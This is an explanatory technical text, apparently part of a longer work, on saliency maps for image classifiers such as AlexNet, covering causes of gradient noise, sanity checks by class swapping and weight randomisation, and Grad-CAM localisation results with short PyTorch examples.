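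Another of their experiments compared object and background features inside the network. In 100 correctly classified images, they outlined the object by hand or with software, then set activations to zero in random order, either on the object or on the background. Removing object features reduced the correct class's lead over the other classes far more than removing background features did. However, the feature maps seemed to retain both kinds about equally. This observation is central to the explanation, but the group made it by looking at pictures and left measuring it to later work.

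In Inception v4, they also followed the gradient backwards layer by layer. Background signals were fairly weak near the output and grew towards the pixels. Their remedy, Rectified Gradient, therefore removes weak signals at every layer. A unit passes gradient back only if

activation × gradient > τ

They usually set the threshold τ at the 98th percentile of these products in each layer. For a photograph of a butterfly, thresholds between the 80th and 90th percentiles kept the insect and some of the flowers and grass around it, and thresholds above the 95th kept mainly the spots on its wings.

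Any rule this strict produces a sparse picture, whatever caused the noise. As a check, Kim and colleagues kept only the brightest 5% of the other methods' maps, and these still had more background noise. They also blanked out pixels in the order each map gave, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. Lower values are better in both columns:

| Ranking of the pixels | Highest-ranked pixels removed | Lowest-ranked pixels removed |
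|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Plain gradient | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.554 | 0.444 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.543 | 0.419 |
| Rectified Gradient | 0.539 | 0.338 |

Rectified Gradient was clearly the best at finding pixels the network doesn't need, as the explanation predicts. The plain gradient did no better than chance at either task, at least on these small images.

### Weights that subtract the background

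A bright background pixel may also be doing necessary work. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, use an example with two pixels. The first contains the signal y, which the network has to find, plus a disturbance d, such as the brightness of the lighting. The second contains only d:

x₁ = y + d, x₂ = d

The weights (1, −1) recover the signal, because x₁ − x₂ = y. These weights are also the gradient, so the two pixels are equally bright in the map, although the second contains no signal. If the light is only half as strong at the second pixel, the weights have to be (1, −2), and the pixel without signal becomes the brighter one.

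Averaging can't fix this, because the example is linear and the gradient is the same for every image. SmoothGrad therefore returns (1, −1) however many noisy copies it averages. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients multiply each weight by its pixel value, so the disturbance remains in both results. For y = 0.5 and d = 2, they give 2.5 and −2.

Kindermans and colleagues tested whether a trained VGG-16 has weights of this kind. VGG-16 is deeper than AlexNet but is also built from plain convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling. For each unit, they estimated the signal in its input using a direction, subtracted the estimate, and checked how well the remainder could still predict the unit's output. If the estimate is good, the remainder predicts the output poorly. The unit's own weights gave a fair estimate in the first layer, but in higher layers they did not do much better than a random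 direction. Directions learned from data did much better in every layer.

The learned direction, or pattern, comes from how each input varies together with the output:

a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

In the two-pixel example, only the first pixel varies with y, so a = (1, 0), and the map marks the correct pixel. The proposed remedy, PatternNet, runs the usual backward pass with such patterns in place of the weights. It refines the patterns by treating active and inactive ReLUs separately. Estimating them for VGG-16 took three to four hours on four graphics processors.

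They then divided the photograph into 9 by 9 pixel patches and replaced up to 100 of them with their average colour, in the order given by a map. The network's confidence fell fastest, by a wide margin, when the order came from the related PatternAttribution maps, which multiply the weights by the refined patterns. The simple formula above did worse on this test than the weights themselves, so the success depends on the refinement as well as the general idea.

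The two-pixel example explains bright pixels beside an object better than specks far from it, because comparing two pixels is useful only if the same disturbance affects both. In a photograph, such pixels are often neighbours.

### Strides, pooling and filtering

The uneven coverage in AlexNet's first layer and the max pooling after it add fine patterns to the gradient regardless of what the photograph shows. This explanation, unlike the others, implies that the patterns should already be there before training and should weaken if the pooling changes.

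*Saliency strikes back* reports that the fine detail in ResNet50's gradient jumped at each max pooling step during the backward pass. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend. Replacing max pooling with average pooling, which spreads each signal evenly over its neighbourhood, markedly reduced the fine detail. The results for VGG16 were much the same.

The paper's remedy, FORGrad, converts the gradient into waves across the picture and deletes those above a cut-off frequency. It chooses the cut-off for each network and method by trying many values on 1,280 images and keeping the one with the best faithfulness score. On other images, the scores for ResNet50 were:

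| Method | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × pixel value | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |

SmoothGrad gains the most from filtering, so averaging over noisy copies and filtering the picture must remove partly different noise. The measure somewhat favours smooth maps, because removing clumps of pixels hides a feature better than removing scattered ones. A second measure, which uses random sets of pixels, barely changed with filtering. The paper argues that this second measure is biased towards fine detail.

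The filtered gradient also predicted changes in the network's output almost as well as the original gradient did, which is the paper's main reason for regarding the fine detail as noise. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) likewise treats pooling as the likely cause of gradient methods' poor results on convolutional networks, and includes FORGrad in its comparison.

Herdt and colleagues removed the checkerboard at its source by replacing most of the strided convolutions in ResNets, which skip positions, with a smoother way of shrinking the feature maps. They trained the replacements to imitate the originals. Accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points, and maps computed in hidden layers became smoother. Averaged over three ImageNet networks, the new maps did 2% better when pixels were added in order of importance but 12% worse when pixels were removed. Herdt and colleagues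 suggest that the original network may depend more on some pixels than on others because of its strides, in which case the grid in the map would accurately show that dependence.

FORGrad's published tests don't include AlexNet. AlexNet's stride of 4 produces a pattern that repeats every four pixels, and a blur with a standard deviation of 6 pixels would remove it almost completely. In the pointing game, a blur of about that size improved the scores only slightly, so the fine pattern seems to affect the map's appearance more than the position of its brightest region.

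### Could the map be right?

Smilkov and colleagues mention the possibility that the scattered pixels really are central to the network's decision. The map is right in the narrow sense that back-propagation computes the derivatives correctly. The effects of tiny changes also add up. If each of AlexNet's 150,528 inputs has a derivative of only 0.0001 per brightness level, changing each by one level in its favourable direction raises the score by about 15, as long as the linear approximation holds. Adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a network misclassify them, exploit this kind of sensitivity.

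Mehrpanah and Gamba's group defend a broader version of the view. They argue that a grainy map reflects a network whose output changes sharply with its input, and that ReLUs are partly responsible. To test this, they trained networks of identical design with softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz))

A large β makes the activation function almost a ReLU, while a small β makes it a gentle curve. With β = 0.9, the expected frequency of the plain gradient fell from 0.390 to 0.202, lower than with SmoothGrad on the ReLU network. Training stopped at a set accuracy to keep the comparison fair. The smoother networks' maps needed no cleaning up afterwards, so they described the network rather than a smoothed substitute.

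This is good evidence that much of the grain comes from the function the network computes. The smoother networks are similarly accurate, which suggests that the task doesn't require the scattered pixels, and the evidence doesn't show that a ReLU network needs them to recognise a cat. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

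### Which causes can act together?

Most of the seven explanations can be true at once. A single map from a trained network can be affected by pooling patterns, saturated whisker detectors and weights that subtract the lighting. The fluctuation and frequency explanations also overlap, because the slope changes so quickly partly due to strides, pooling and ReLUs.

The remedies help to separate the causes of noise. SmoothGrad flattens the wave example but leaves the middle pixel at zero in the three-pixel example, because the noise it adds makes positive and negative slopes equally likely. It also doesn't change the two-pixel lighting example. Noise that remains in a map after heavy averaging is therefore more likely to come from cancellation, from weights that subtract a disturbance, or from the fixed pattern of the strides.

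| Proposed cause | Closest test | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Positive and negative evidence in AlexNet and VGG-16 | Indirect |
| Rapid fluctuation | Derivatives along a tiny path in Inception v3 | Direct, but for one pixel |
| Saturation | Graininess of integrated gradients on two networks | Weak as a cause of speckle |
| Irrelevant features | Random patch in CIFAR-10 training images | Moderate, open to another reading |
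| Weights that subtract | Signal estimates for the units of VGG-16 | Good within single units |
| Strides and pooling | Change of pooling in ResNet50 and VGG16 | Strong |
| Faithful map | Softplus in place of ReLU in small networks | Strong for sensitivity, weak for necessity |

The main disagreement is about the bright background. Kim and colleagues consider it irrelevant material that the network failed to filter out, while in Kindermans and colleagues' account, some of it comes from the network filtering out such material. Removing the background would help test these explanations, because the score should barely change if Kim and colleagues are right but become less reliable if Kindermans and colleagues are. A single backward pass through an untrained AlexNet would be a useful first test of the strides and pooling, because any pattern in that map can't come from learning.

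## Do the maps depend on the class and on what the network has learned?

If a saliency map shows where AlexNet detects a cat, the map for "dog" on the same image should be different, and replacing the trained weights with random numbers should ruin the map. Neither check needs boxes or outlines. Researchers took up these checks largely because of two methods, the deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation, whose maps look far sharper than the plain gradient. The sharp maps depend very little on the class or the weights. The plain gradient depends on them more, but researchers disagree about how much more, and a study that swapped classes in AlexNet found little change.

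### Three ways back through a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus used the deconvolutional network in 2013 to show which pattern in a photograph had activated a chosen unit inside an AlexNet-type network. They set every other activation in the unit's layer to zero and worked back to the pixels by repeating three steps. Unpooling puts each value back where the maximum was before pooling, rectification sets negative values to zero, and filtering applies the flipped filters. They included rectification because a feature map has no negative values after a ReLU, so a valid reconstruction shouldn't have any either.

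The backward pass also unpools and filters when it computes a gradient. Simonyan and colleagues pointed this out soon afterwards and concluded that computing a gradient differs from applying the deconvolutional network only at the ReLUs. The backward pass lets a signal through a ReLU if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass, whereas the deconvolutional network lets it through if the signal itself is positive, regardless of the forward input.

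Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues required both conditions in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) and called the result guided backpropagation. They had trained an ImageNet network without max pooling that was about as accurate as AlexNet. Because there were no pooling positions to record, the deconvolutional method produced no recognisable structure for the network's higher layers, but guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures with or without pooling.

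In the table, z is a ReLU's input in the forward pass and g is the signal arriving from the layer above. The last column shows the result of each rule for four units with z = (2, −1, 3, −2) and g = (0.5, 0.4, −0.3, −0.6).

| Method | Passes g on if | Signals after the ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | z > 0 | 0.5, 0, −0.3, 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | g > 0 | 0.5, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and g > 0 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |

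Only the plain gradient is a true derivative, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge. A pixel's brightness in a guided map therefore doesn't measure how much the score would change if the pixel changed.

### Keeping only the evidence for presence

A negative signal at a unit means that more activity there would lower the output. Springenberg's group dropped these signals to leave only the units that support the chosen output. Guerzhoy gives the same reason in terms of detectors, saying that a viewer wants to know which features a neuron has found, not which ones it hasn't. In *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Joshi and Guerzhoy explain that a pixel can raise an output by activating a feature that supports it or by activating a feature that switches another one off. They want the map to show only pixels that work in the first way.

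Guerzhoy's handout, however, describes a stricter rule than the published one. The published rule sums all the signals that reach a unit, including those that came through negative weights, and sets the total to zero if it is negative. The handout's rule sets each negative local derivative (the rate at which one unit changes with a unit in the layer below) to zero before summing, which in effect removes the negative weights.

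The two rules give different maps for the three-pixel example of cancellation, in which the filter (1, −1) responds at two positions and the score is the sum of both responses. Both ReLUs receive a signal of 1, so the published rule drops nothing and returns the ordinary gradient, (1, 0, −1). The handout's rule changes the filter to (1, 0), so the first response passes 1 to the first pixel, the second passes 1 to the middle pixel, and the map is (1, 1, 0).

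So the published rule doesn't prevent cancellation between two detections that both count for the class. It does help when one counts for the class and the other against it, as in Guerzhoy's example of a pixel that feeds both a cat-eye and a dog-ear detector. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal from the ear detector, so a pixel that was dark because the two effects cancelled becomes bright.

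Removing negative weights leaves out pixels that help the detector by being dark. The filter (1, −1) depends on a dark pixel on the right as much as a bright one on the left, but the handout's rule marks only the bright one. A dark pupil, for example, is good evidence that an eye is present.

Joshi and Guerzhoy used their version of the method to explain a network that classifies photographs by which of four orientations they are in. For one photograph that the network got wrong, the map outlined a wine glass. They suggested that the network had mistaken the glass for a hanging light fixture, though they call such interpretations speculative. This one would be more convincing if the outline faded when they computed the map for a different orientation.

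### Swapping the class in AlexNet

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, ran a test of this kind on AlexNet. They passed a photograph of a house through the network once and kept the record of open ReLUs and pooling winners. Then they computed maps from three starting points: the most active unit in a layer, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units. They did this for the class scores and for the last pooling layer, using the deconvolutional network, the plain gradient, and their DeSaliNet, a close relative of guided backpropagation.

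All three methods, including the plain gradient, gave almost the same picture from each of the three starting points, particularly when these were class scores. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the gradient and DeSaliNet highlight whatever foreground object the network has detected, and that choosing a different class does not change which object is highlighted.

The formula for the backward pass makes this plausible. When the class changes from "cat" to "dog", the 4,096 signals at the start of the calculation change, but the open gates, the pooling winners and the filters below stay the same. Gates tend to be open where the network has detected something, so signals for any class can pass there, and few can pass where most gates are closed.

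A clear weakness of the comparison is that Mahendran and Vedaldi judged it by eye, from pictures whose brightness they had rescaled, and gave no measure of how similar the maps are. A house photograph has one main object, so it is also an easy case for a map that doesn't depend on the class. A photograph of a cat beside a dog would be a harder test.

They did measure how well the maps find a foreground object of any kind. They took 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the main object, computed the map for the highest-scoring class and passed it to GrabCut, a colour segmentation program similar to the one used in 2013. These are the results for AlexNet:

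| Starting map | Pixels labelled correctly | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 82.8% | 57.1% |
| DeSaliNet | 82.3% | 55.6% |
| Deconvolutional network | 75.9% | 48.3% |
| Fixed blob, no network | 79.0% | 46.3% |

The crisp DeSaliNet maps were no better than the speckled gradient maps. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect that GrabCut works better from a diffuse map than from one that marks mainly the edges and leaves holes inside the object. Only 215 of the 445 categories in this collection were among AlexNet's 1,000 classes. The maps often marked objects for which the network had no correct label, so they can evidently locate an object without locating a class.

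### How guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why the sharp maps do not depend on the class. They start from a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, all with random weights, so the network has learned nothing. They prove that guided backpropagation still approximately recovers the input image if there are enough filters.

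The proof averages over a large number of random filters. For a patch of two pixels with values (1, 0), a filter's response equals its first weight, so the ReLU is open only for filters whose first weight is positive. Averaged over these filters, the first weight is positive and the second, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, is zero. The average filter therefore points in the direction (1, 0), which is the patch itself. The same holds for a patch of any size, and putting all the patches back in their places gives a version of the photograph.

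This works only if the signals that multiply the filters are all positive, which guided backpropagation ensures by dropping the negative ones. In the plain gradient, positive and negative signals are equally common in a random network, so the copies of the patch cancel and only noise remains. The deconvolutional network also gives noise unless the network has max pooling. The units that max pooling selects mostly have open ReLUs, so recording their positions mostly limits the signal to such units, a condition the deconvolutional network otherwise lacks.

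Nie and colleagues confirmed these predictions with a photograph of a tabby cat. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network both produced finely detailed images of the cat, while the plain gradient produced noise. The effect needs small filters, because averaging over a few hundred filters can recover a small patch but not a whole image. A fully connected network with 70,000 random units could not recover the image as well as a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

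The theory is less rigorous for a trained VGG-16. Nie and colleagues argue that each unit in the first fully connected layer gives nearly the same filtered copy of the photograph, so any positive mixture of the units does too. They show that two units have similar distributions of weights, but this is weak evidence because the units can still have those weights in different places. A more direct experiment gives better support. They kept the trained convolutional layers, gave the fully connected layers random weights, and obtained almost the same guided map as before.

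*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) compares guided maps for AlexNet with those for GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, and reports that networks with lower error had more sharply focused maps. According to the theory, however, recovering a patch takes more filters when the filters are larger. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters with 363 weights each, while VGG-16's has 64 filters with 27 each. Some of the difference in sharpness may therefore come from filter size rather than from what the networks have learned to recognise.

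### Does the plain gradient depend on the class?

Nie's group also measured class-dependence on 10,000 ImageNet images with VGG-16. For each image, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between the maps. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for the other two methods. In another test, they altered a panda photograph very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided map stayed almost the same.

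They conclude that the plain gradient is class-sensitive and cite Mahendran and Vedaldi as having observed this before, although that paper reports almost no change between classes for AlexNet. The two results come from different networks and different kinds of comparison. If the maps for "cat" and "dog" both consisted of speckle inside the same cat-shaped region, with different pixels bright in each, they would look the same to a viewer, but the pixel-by-pixel distance between them would be large.

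The distance was also large in a VGG-16 with random weights, where the class names mean nothing, so a large distance can't show that the gradient reflects what the network has learned about a class. Showing that requires checking whether the brightness moves to the right object.

The best evidence that the gradient of an AlexNet-type network depends on the class comes from the pointing game. On photographs with several kinds of object, the brightest point of CNN-S's map lands on the named class more often than the centre of the image does. A class-blind map would have the same brightest point for every class in a photograph. It could still score well where objects overlap, such as a rider on a horse, so the result doesn't rule out a large class-blind part. Two other networks score near chance on the grid test, which also suggests that much of the speckle stays in the same place when the class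 changes.

### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the second check into a standard test. They replaced the weights of a trained network's last layer with random numbers, then those of the layer before it, and so on down to the first. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. In a variation, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained. They tested Inception v3 on ImageNet and small networks on images of digits and clothing, but not AlexNet.

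They compared maps with four measures, including the rank correlation between the two maps' pixel values, with and without their signs, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares images patch by patch. Gradient maps scored practically zero on every measure when compared with pure noise, so a clearly higher score would mean that two maps had something in common.

The gradient map changed as Adebayo's group randomized the network's weights, which they count as passing their test. The guided backpropagation map did not change, however many layers they randomized. They also applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, and the map looked the same with trained weights as with completely random ones.

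Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values gave mixed results. In maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers were given random weights, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and new maps stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost at once. The shape comes from the photograph. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, the two products also looked alike.

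The other test used a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. For a handwritten zero, its gradient map differed substantially from that of a network trained on the correct labels. The guided map also changed, but it still marked most of the digit, and an unsuspecting viewer would find it plausible.

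Adebayo's group compare the methods that fail to an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. The plain gradient can pick up edges too. In a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum, the derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are open. In an evenly coloured area, all nine have the same state, so the derivative is constant. It changes at an edge. Convolution itself may therefore produce some of the outline in a gradient map of a cat. The scrambling test would reveal this only if some of the outline survived.

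Scrambling only AlexNet's last layer is almost the same experiment as Mahendran and Vedaldi's. It gives the gradient for "cat" 4,096 random starting weights and leaves the layers below intact, much as choosing a random class does. Their pictures suggest that the bright region in AlexNet's map would hardly move, even if the pixel-by-pixel correlation with the original map fell sharply.

### A competition between classes

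Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, investigated whether the fault lay in using one class at a time. They trained an AlexNet on handwritten digits, gave it an image of a 3 and multiplied the gradient of each class score by the pixel values. The 3 was clearly visible in every map, including those for "5" and "7".

Their remedy lets the classes compete for each pixel. In a ReLU network without added constants, the products of gradient and pixel value add up exactly to the class score, so each product can serve as a pixel's vote for the class. A positive vote stays in the cat map only if no other class gets a higher one from that pixel, and a negative vote stays only if no other class gets a lower one. All other pixels become zero. With three classes, it might look like this:

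| Pixel | Vote for cat | Vote for dog | Vote for car | Value in the cat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisker | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fur | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Floppy ear | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.6 |

The log probability also compares a class with the other classes, but it does so by subtracting an average weighted by their probabilities. Here, any one of the other classes can remove a pixel, no matter how improbable that class is.

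Scrambling any layer of VGG-19 left the competitive map almost blank. Gupta and Arora expected this, because in a random network every class is equally likely to win a pixel. With 1,000 classes, the chosen one should keep only one or two values in a thousand. The method therefore passes this test largely because there are so many classes, and passing is little evidence that the pixels kept in a trained network are the right ones. Gupta and Arora argue theoretically that a high-scoring class keeps a good share of its votes, and they describe the trained maps as comparable in quality to those made without competition. For AlexNet, the votes would sum to the score only approximately because of the network's added constants, and the method would need 1,000 backward passes per photograph.

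### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should change when the weights do. They object to using the amount of change as a measure of quality. Their first argument concerns noise. For two map patches A and B, the SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero as well. A method that ignored the network and printed fresh random noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient may do well on the test partly because of its speckle.

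Their other main argument is that scrambling from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, no later layer can, whether its weights are trained or random, so an accurate map must leave the lake dark in both cases. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed a unit through random weights. According to the theorem of Binder and colleagues, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. Regions with strong activations should therefore dominate an accurate map before and after scrambling. Both points apply to AlexNet. A further point, that skip connections carry information past the scrambled weights, applies only to ResNets.

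Binder's group also found that guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, identified more influential regions than the plain gradient, which passes it. With three later networks and 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced up to 30 of the highest-ranked regions in each image with a blurred copy and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. Blurring may have favoured guided backpropagation, since it removes edges and texture, which guided maps mark. The group note that different ways of altering the image give different results.

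Other critics question how widely the verdicts apply. Binder and colleagues cite Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients pass if the test keeps the signs, and Yona and Greenfeld, who traced some failures to the choice of task. The verdict on guided backpropagation is better supported than most, because Nie's theory predicts it and results from the random VGG-16 show it directly.

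### What a pass means for location

Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that the bright pixels are on the object, or even that the map is informative, since random noise passes too. A map in which the boat is dark could also pass if the network recognises boats by the surrounding water.

A method can also fail these tests and still mark the object. DeSaliNet's maps were nearly as good as the gradient's for segmenting foreground objects with AlexNet, and an edge detector would outline a cat on a plain rug well. But a map from a method that fails can't be used as evidence of what the network has learned. Sharp whiskers in a guided map show that the photograph contains whiskers, but they could appear even if the network's weights were random.

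Both checks are easy to run on torchvision's AlexNet. This code continues from the earlier example and uses the class score:

```python
from scipy.stats import spearmanr

def gradient_map(c):
    g, = torch.autograd.grad(model(x)[0, c], x)
    return g.squeeze(0).abs().amax(dim=0).flatten().numpy()

tabby = gradient_map(281)
beagle = gradient_map(162)
print("other class", spearmanr(tabby, beagle)[0])

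layers = [m for m in model.modules() if hasattr(m, "reset_parameters")]
for layer in reversed(layers):               # last layer first
    layer.reset_parameters()                 # new random weights
    print(layer, spearmanr(tabby, gradient_map(281))[0])
```

The maps are noisy, so the correlations need a baseline. One option is to add invisible noise to the photograph and compare the trained network's "tabby" maps from before and after. If even those agree poorly, a low correlation after scrambling is weak evidence that the maps depend on what the network has learned. Blurring the maps before comparing them reduces the speckle, so the test better measures whether they highlight the same locations. For the class check, the most informative photograph has a cat on one side and a beagle on the other, because the blurred maps for the two classes should then peak on different animals.

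## Do maps from deeper layers locate a class better?

AlexNet's saliency maps for "cat" and "dog" can highlight the same region because both signals pass back through the same open gates. Stopping the backward pass at the last convolutional layer avoids most of those gates. That layer still has a 13 by 13 grid of positions, and its 256 feature maps respond to complex patterns such as object parts. The fully connected layers above it mix all the positions together, so their units no longer correspond to particular places in the photograph.

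### Class activation maps

The class activation maps of Zhou and colleagues need a network with a very simple ending. Global average pooling replaces each of the last feature maps with its average, and a single fully connected layer turns the averages into class scores. If f_k(x, y) is the value of feature map k at position (x, y), w_k^c is its weight for class c, and Z is the number of positions, the score is

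S_c = Σ_k w_k^c · (1/Z) Σ_{x,y} f_k(x, y)

Adding up in the other order gives

S_c = (1/Z) Σ_{x,y} M_c(x, y), where M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c f_k(x, y)

M_c is the class activation map. Its average is the class score, so each value is one position's contribution to that score. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the photograph.

For example, two feature maps might each be a 2 by 2 grid. A whisker detector has the value 8 at the top right, a wheel detector has the value 4 at the bottom left, and all other values are zero. If their weights for "cat" are 1 and −1, the cat map is 8 at the top right, −4 at the bottom left and 0 elsewhere. The average of its four values, 1, is the cat score.

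AlexNet has no such weights. Its fully connected layers weight the same feature differently at different positions, and two layers of ReLUs lie between the features and the scores. Zhou's group therefore removed everything after the fifth convolutional layer, including the last max pooling. They added a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, global average pooling and a new output layer, then trained the network further on ImageNet. This network, AlexNet-GAP, keeps the 13 by 13 grid, but its top-1 classification error is 51.1%, compared with 42.6% for AlexNet. A version with two more convolutional layers, AlexNet*-GAP, has an error of 44.9%. Each network's maps explain its own decisions, which can differ from AlexNet's.

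### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found a way to weight the feature maps without rebuilding the network. They compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every value A_ij^k in the last convolutional layer and average it over the positions of each feature map:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_{i,j} ∂S_c/∂A_ij^k

The map is then

L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

The weight α_k^c is proportional to how much the score for class c would rise if feature map k increased slightly at every position. In a network with global average pooling, every derivative for map k equals w_k^c / Z, so Grad-CAM gives the class activation map up to a constant factor, with the negative values removed.

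Removing negative values improves localisation, because they tend to mark other classes. In a test on VGG-16, omitting the final ReLU, which sets them to zero, raised the top-1 localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%.

For torchvision's AlexNet, Grad-CAM takes a few lines, which continue from the earlier code:

```python
A = model.features[:12](x)                   # 1 x 256 x 13 x 13
pooled = model.avgpool(model.features[12](A))
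score = model.classifier(pooled.flatten(1))[0, c]
grad, = torch.autograd.grad(score, A)
alpha = grad.mean(dim=(2, 3), keepdim=True)  # one weight per feature map
cam = (alpha * A).sum(dim=1).relu()          # 1 x 13 x 13
```

Averaging the derivatives can make Grad-CAM highlight regions that don't affect the class output. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* tested this on VGG19 and ResNet152, using the grids in which each photograph has its own classifier output, with two photographs of the same class. Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could affect the chosen output. The derivatives were zero for the other one, but averaging spread the weight over the whole grid. AlexNet's fully connected layers can also use a feature in one place and ignore it in another, so its Grad-CAM maps can have the same error.

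### Boxes drawn from AlexNet's maps

A longer version of the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju (2016), gives localisation errors of 68.3% with one guess and 56.6% with five for an AlexNet from the Caffe library. Each box encloses the largest connected region where the map exceeds 15% of its maximum. The table lists these results with those of Zhou and colleagues for the other maps, with the one-guess error first in each cell and the five-guess error second.

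| Map | Network | Classification error | Localisation error | Right box, given the right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | AlexNet | 42.6%, 19.5% | 65.17%, 52.64% | 61%, 59% |
| Class activation map | AlexNet-GAP | 51.1%, 26.3% | 67.19%, 52.16% | 67%, 65% |
| Class activation map | AlexNet*-GAP | 44.9%, 20.9% | 63.75%, 49.53% | 66%, 64% |
| Grad-CAM | AlexNet (Caffe) | 44.2%, 20.8% | 68.3%, 56.6% | 57%, 55% |

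The last column gives, as before, the share of correctly classified photographs whose box is also right. For the gradient with one guess, 57.4% of photographs have the right class and 34.83% have both the right class and the right box, which gives 61%. This assumes that each network's two error rates come from the same photographs and the same predictions. AlexNet-GAP has a higher plain localisation error than the gradient with one guess, but this is because it classifies worse.

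Comparing the rows is riskier, because the networks differ and each classifies a different set of photographs correctly. AlexNet-GAP's set is smaller and may be easier. Suppose AlexNet correctly classifies every photograph that AlexNet-GAP does, plus harder ones that make up another 8.5% of the total. The gradient would then match AlexNet-GAP's 67% on the shared photographs only if it found the right box for 24% of the harder ones. AlexNet*-GAP is a better comparison. It finds both the class and the box for 36.25% of all photographs, more than the gradient does, even though it classifies slightly fewer correctly than AlexNet. Easier photographs are unlikely to explain its whole lead, but its extra layers and training might.

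Selvaraju and colleagues say that a colour segmentation program produced the gradient boxes for VGG-16, and their figures for those boxes match the ones in Zhou's paper. If the gradient boxes for AlexNet were also made this way, the gradient by itself would do worse than 61%.

Grad-CAM does worst, at 57%, although it is the only deep map in the table from a network with AlexNet's original layers. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM does better than the gradient, with 62% against about 56%. So a deeper map doesn't always give a better box. None of the four does much better than the fixed central box that Dabkowski and Gal tested, which was correct for about 54% of all photographs.

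Box-based scoring also favours maps that cover the whole object. Contrastive excitation backprop has the best pointing-game scores on CNN-S, an AlexNet-type network, but Selvaraju reports that its top-1 localisation error on AlexNet is 92.6%. It tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough to point to the object but not to draw a box around it.

### Why the gradient needs the activations

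A map that shows only the size of the gradient in a deep layer can fail completely to locate a class, as the 2 by 2 example shows. The score is an average over four positions, so its derivative is 0.25 at every position of the whisker map and −0.25 at every position of the wheel map. The largest absolute derivative is 0.25 at every position, so the resulting map is flat, although the network found whiskers only at the top right. The derivative measures how much the score would change with more whisker signal at a position, which is the same whether or not there are whiskers there.

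Zhang and colleagues observed this failure in GoogLeNet, which also ends in average pooling. They took the largest gradient magnitude across the feature maps at three depths, where the maps' shorter sides were 56, 14 and 7 positions long. On the difficult VOC07 photographs, accuracy was similar at the first two depths, but at the third, just before the average pooling, the gradient gave no meaningful map. Their own method, which uses the activations, lost only a little accuracy there.

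The pixel gradient needs this correction less, because it passes back through active ReLUs and max-pooling selections that add some information about location to the map. At GoogLeNet's last layer, the gradient has not yet passed through any of these.

The gradient at AlexNet's last convolutional layer varies across positions, because max pooling and two layers of ReLUs come after that layer and the fully connected weights differ from position to position. The gradient still leaves out how strongly each feature responded. Multiplying each derivative by the activation at the same position includes this. In the example, the products are 8 × 0.25 = 2 for the whiskers and 4 × (−0.25) = −1 for the wheel, which add up to the score of 1. Replacing alpha with grad in the last line of the code above makes this change and also avoids Grad-CAM's averaging.

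### Does the brightness move to the right class?

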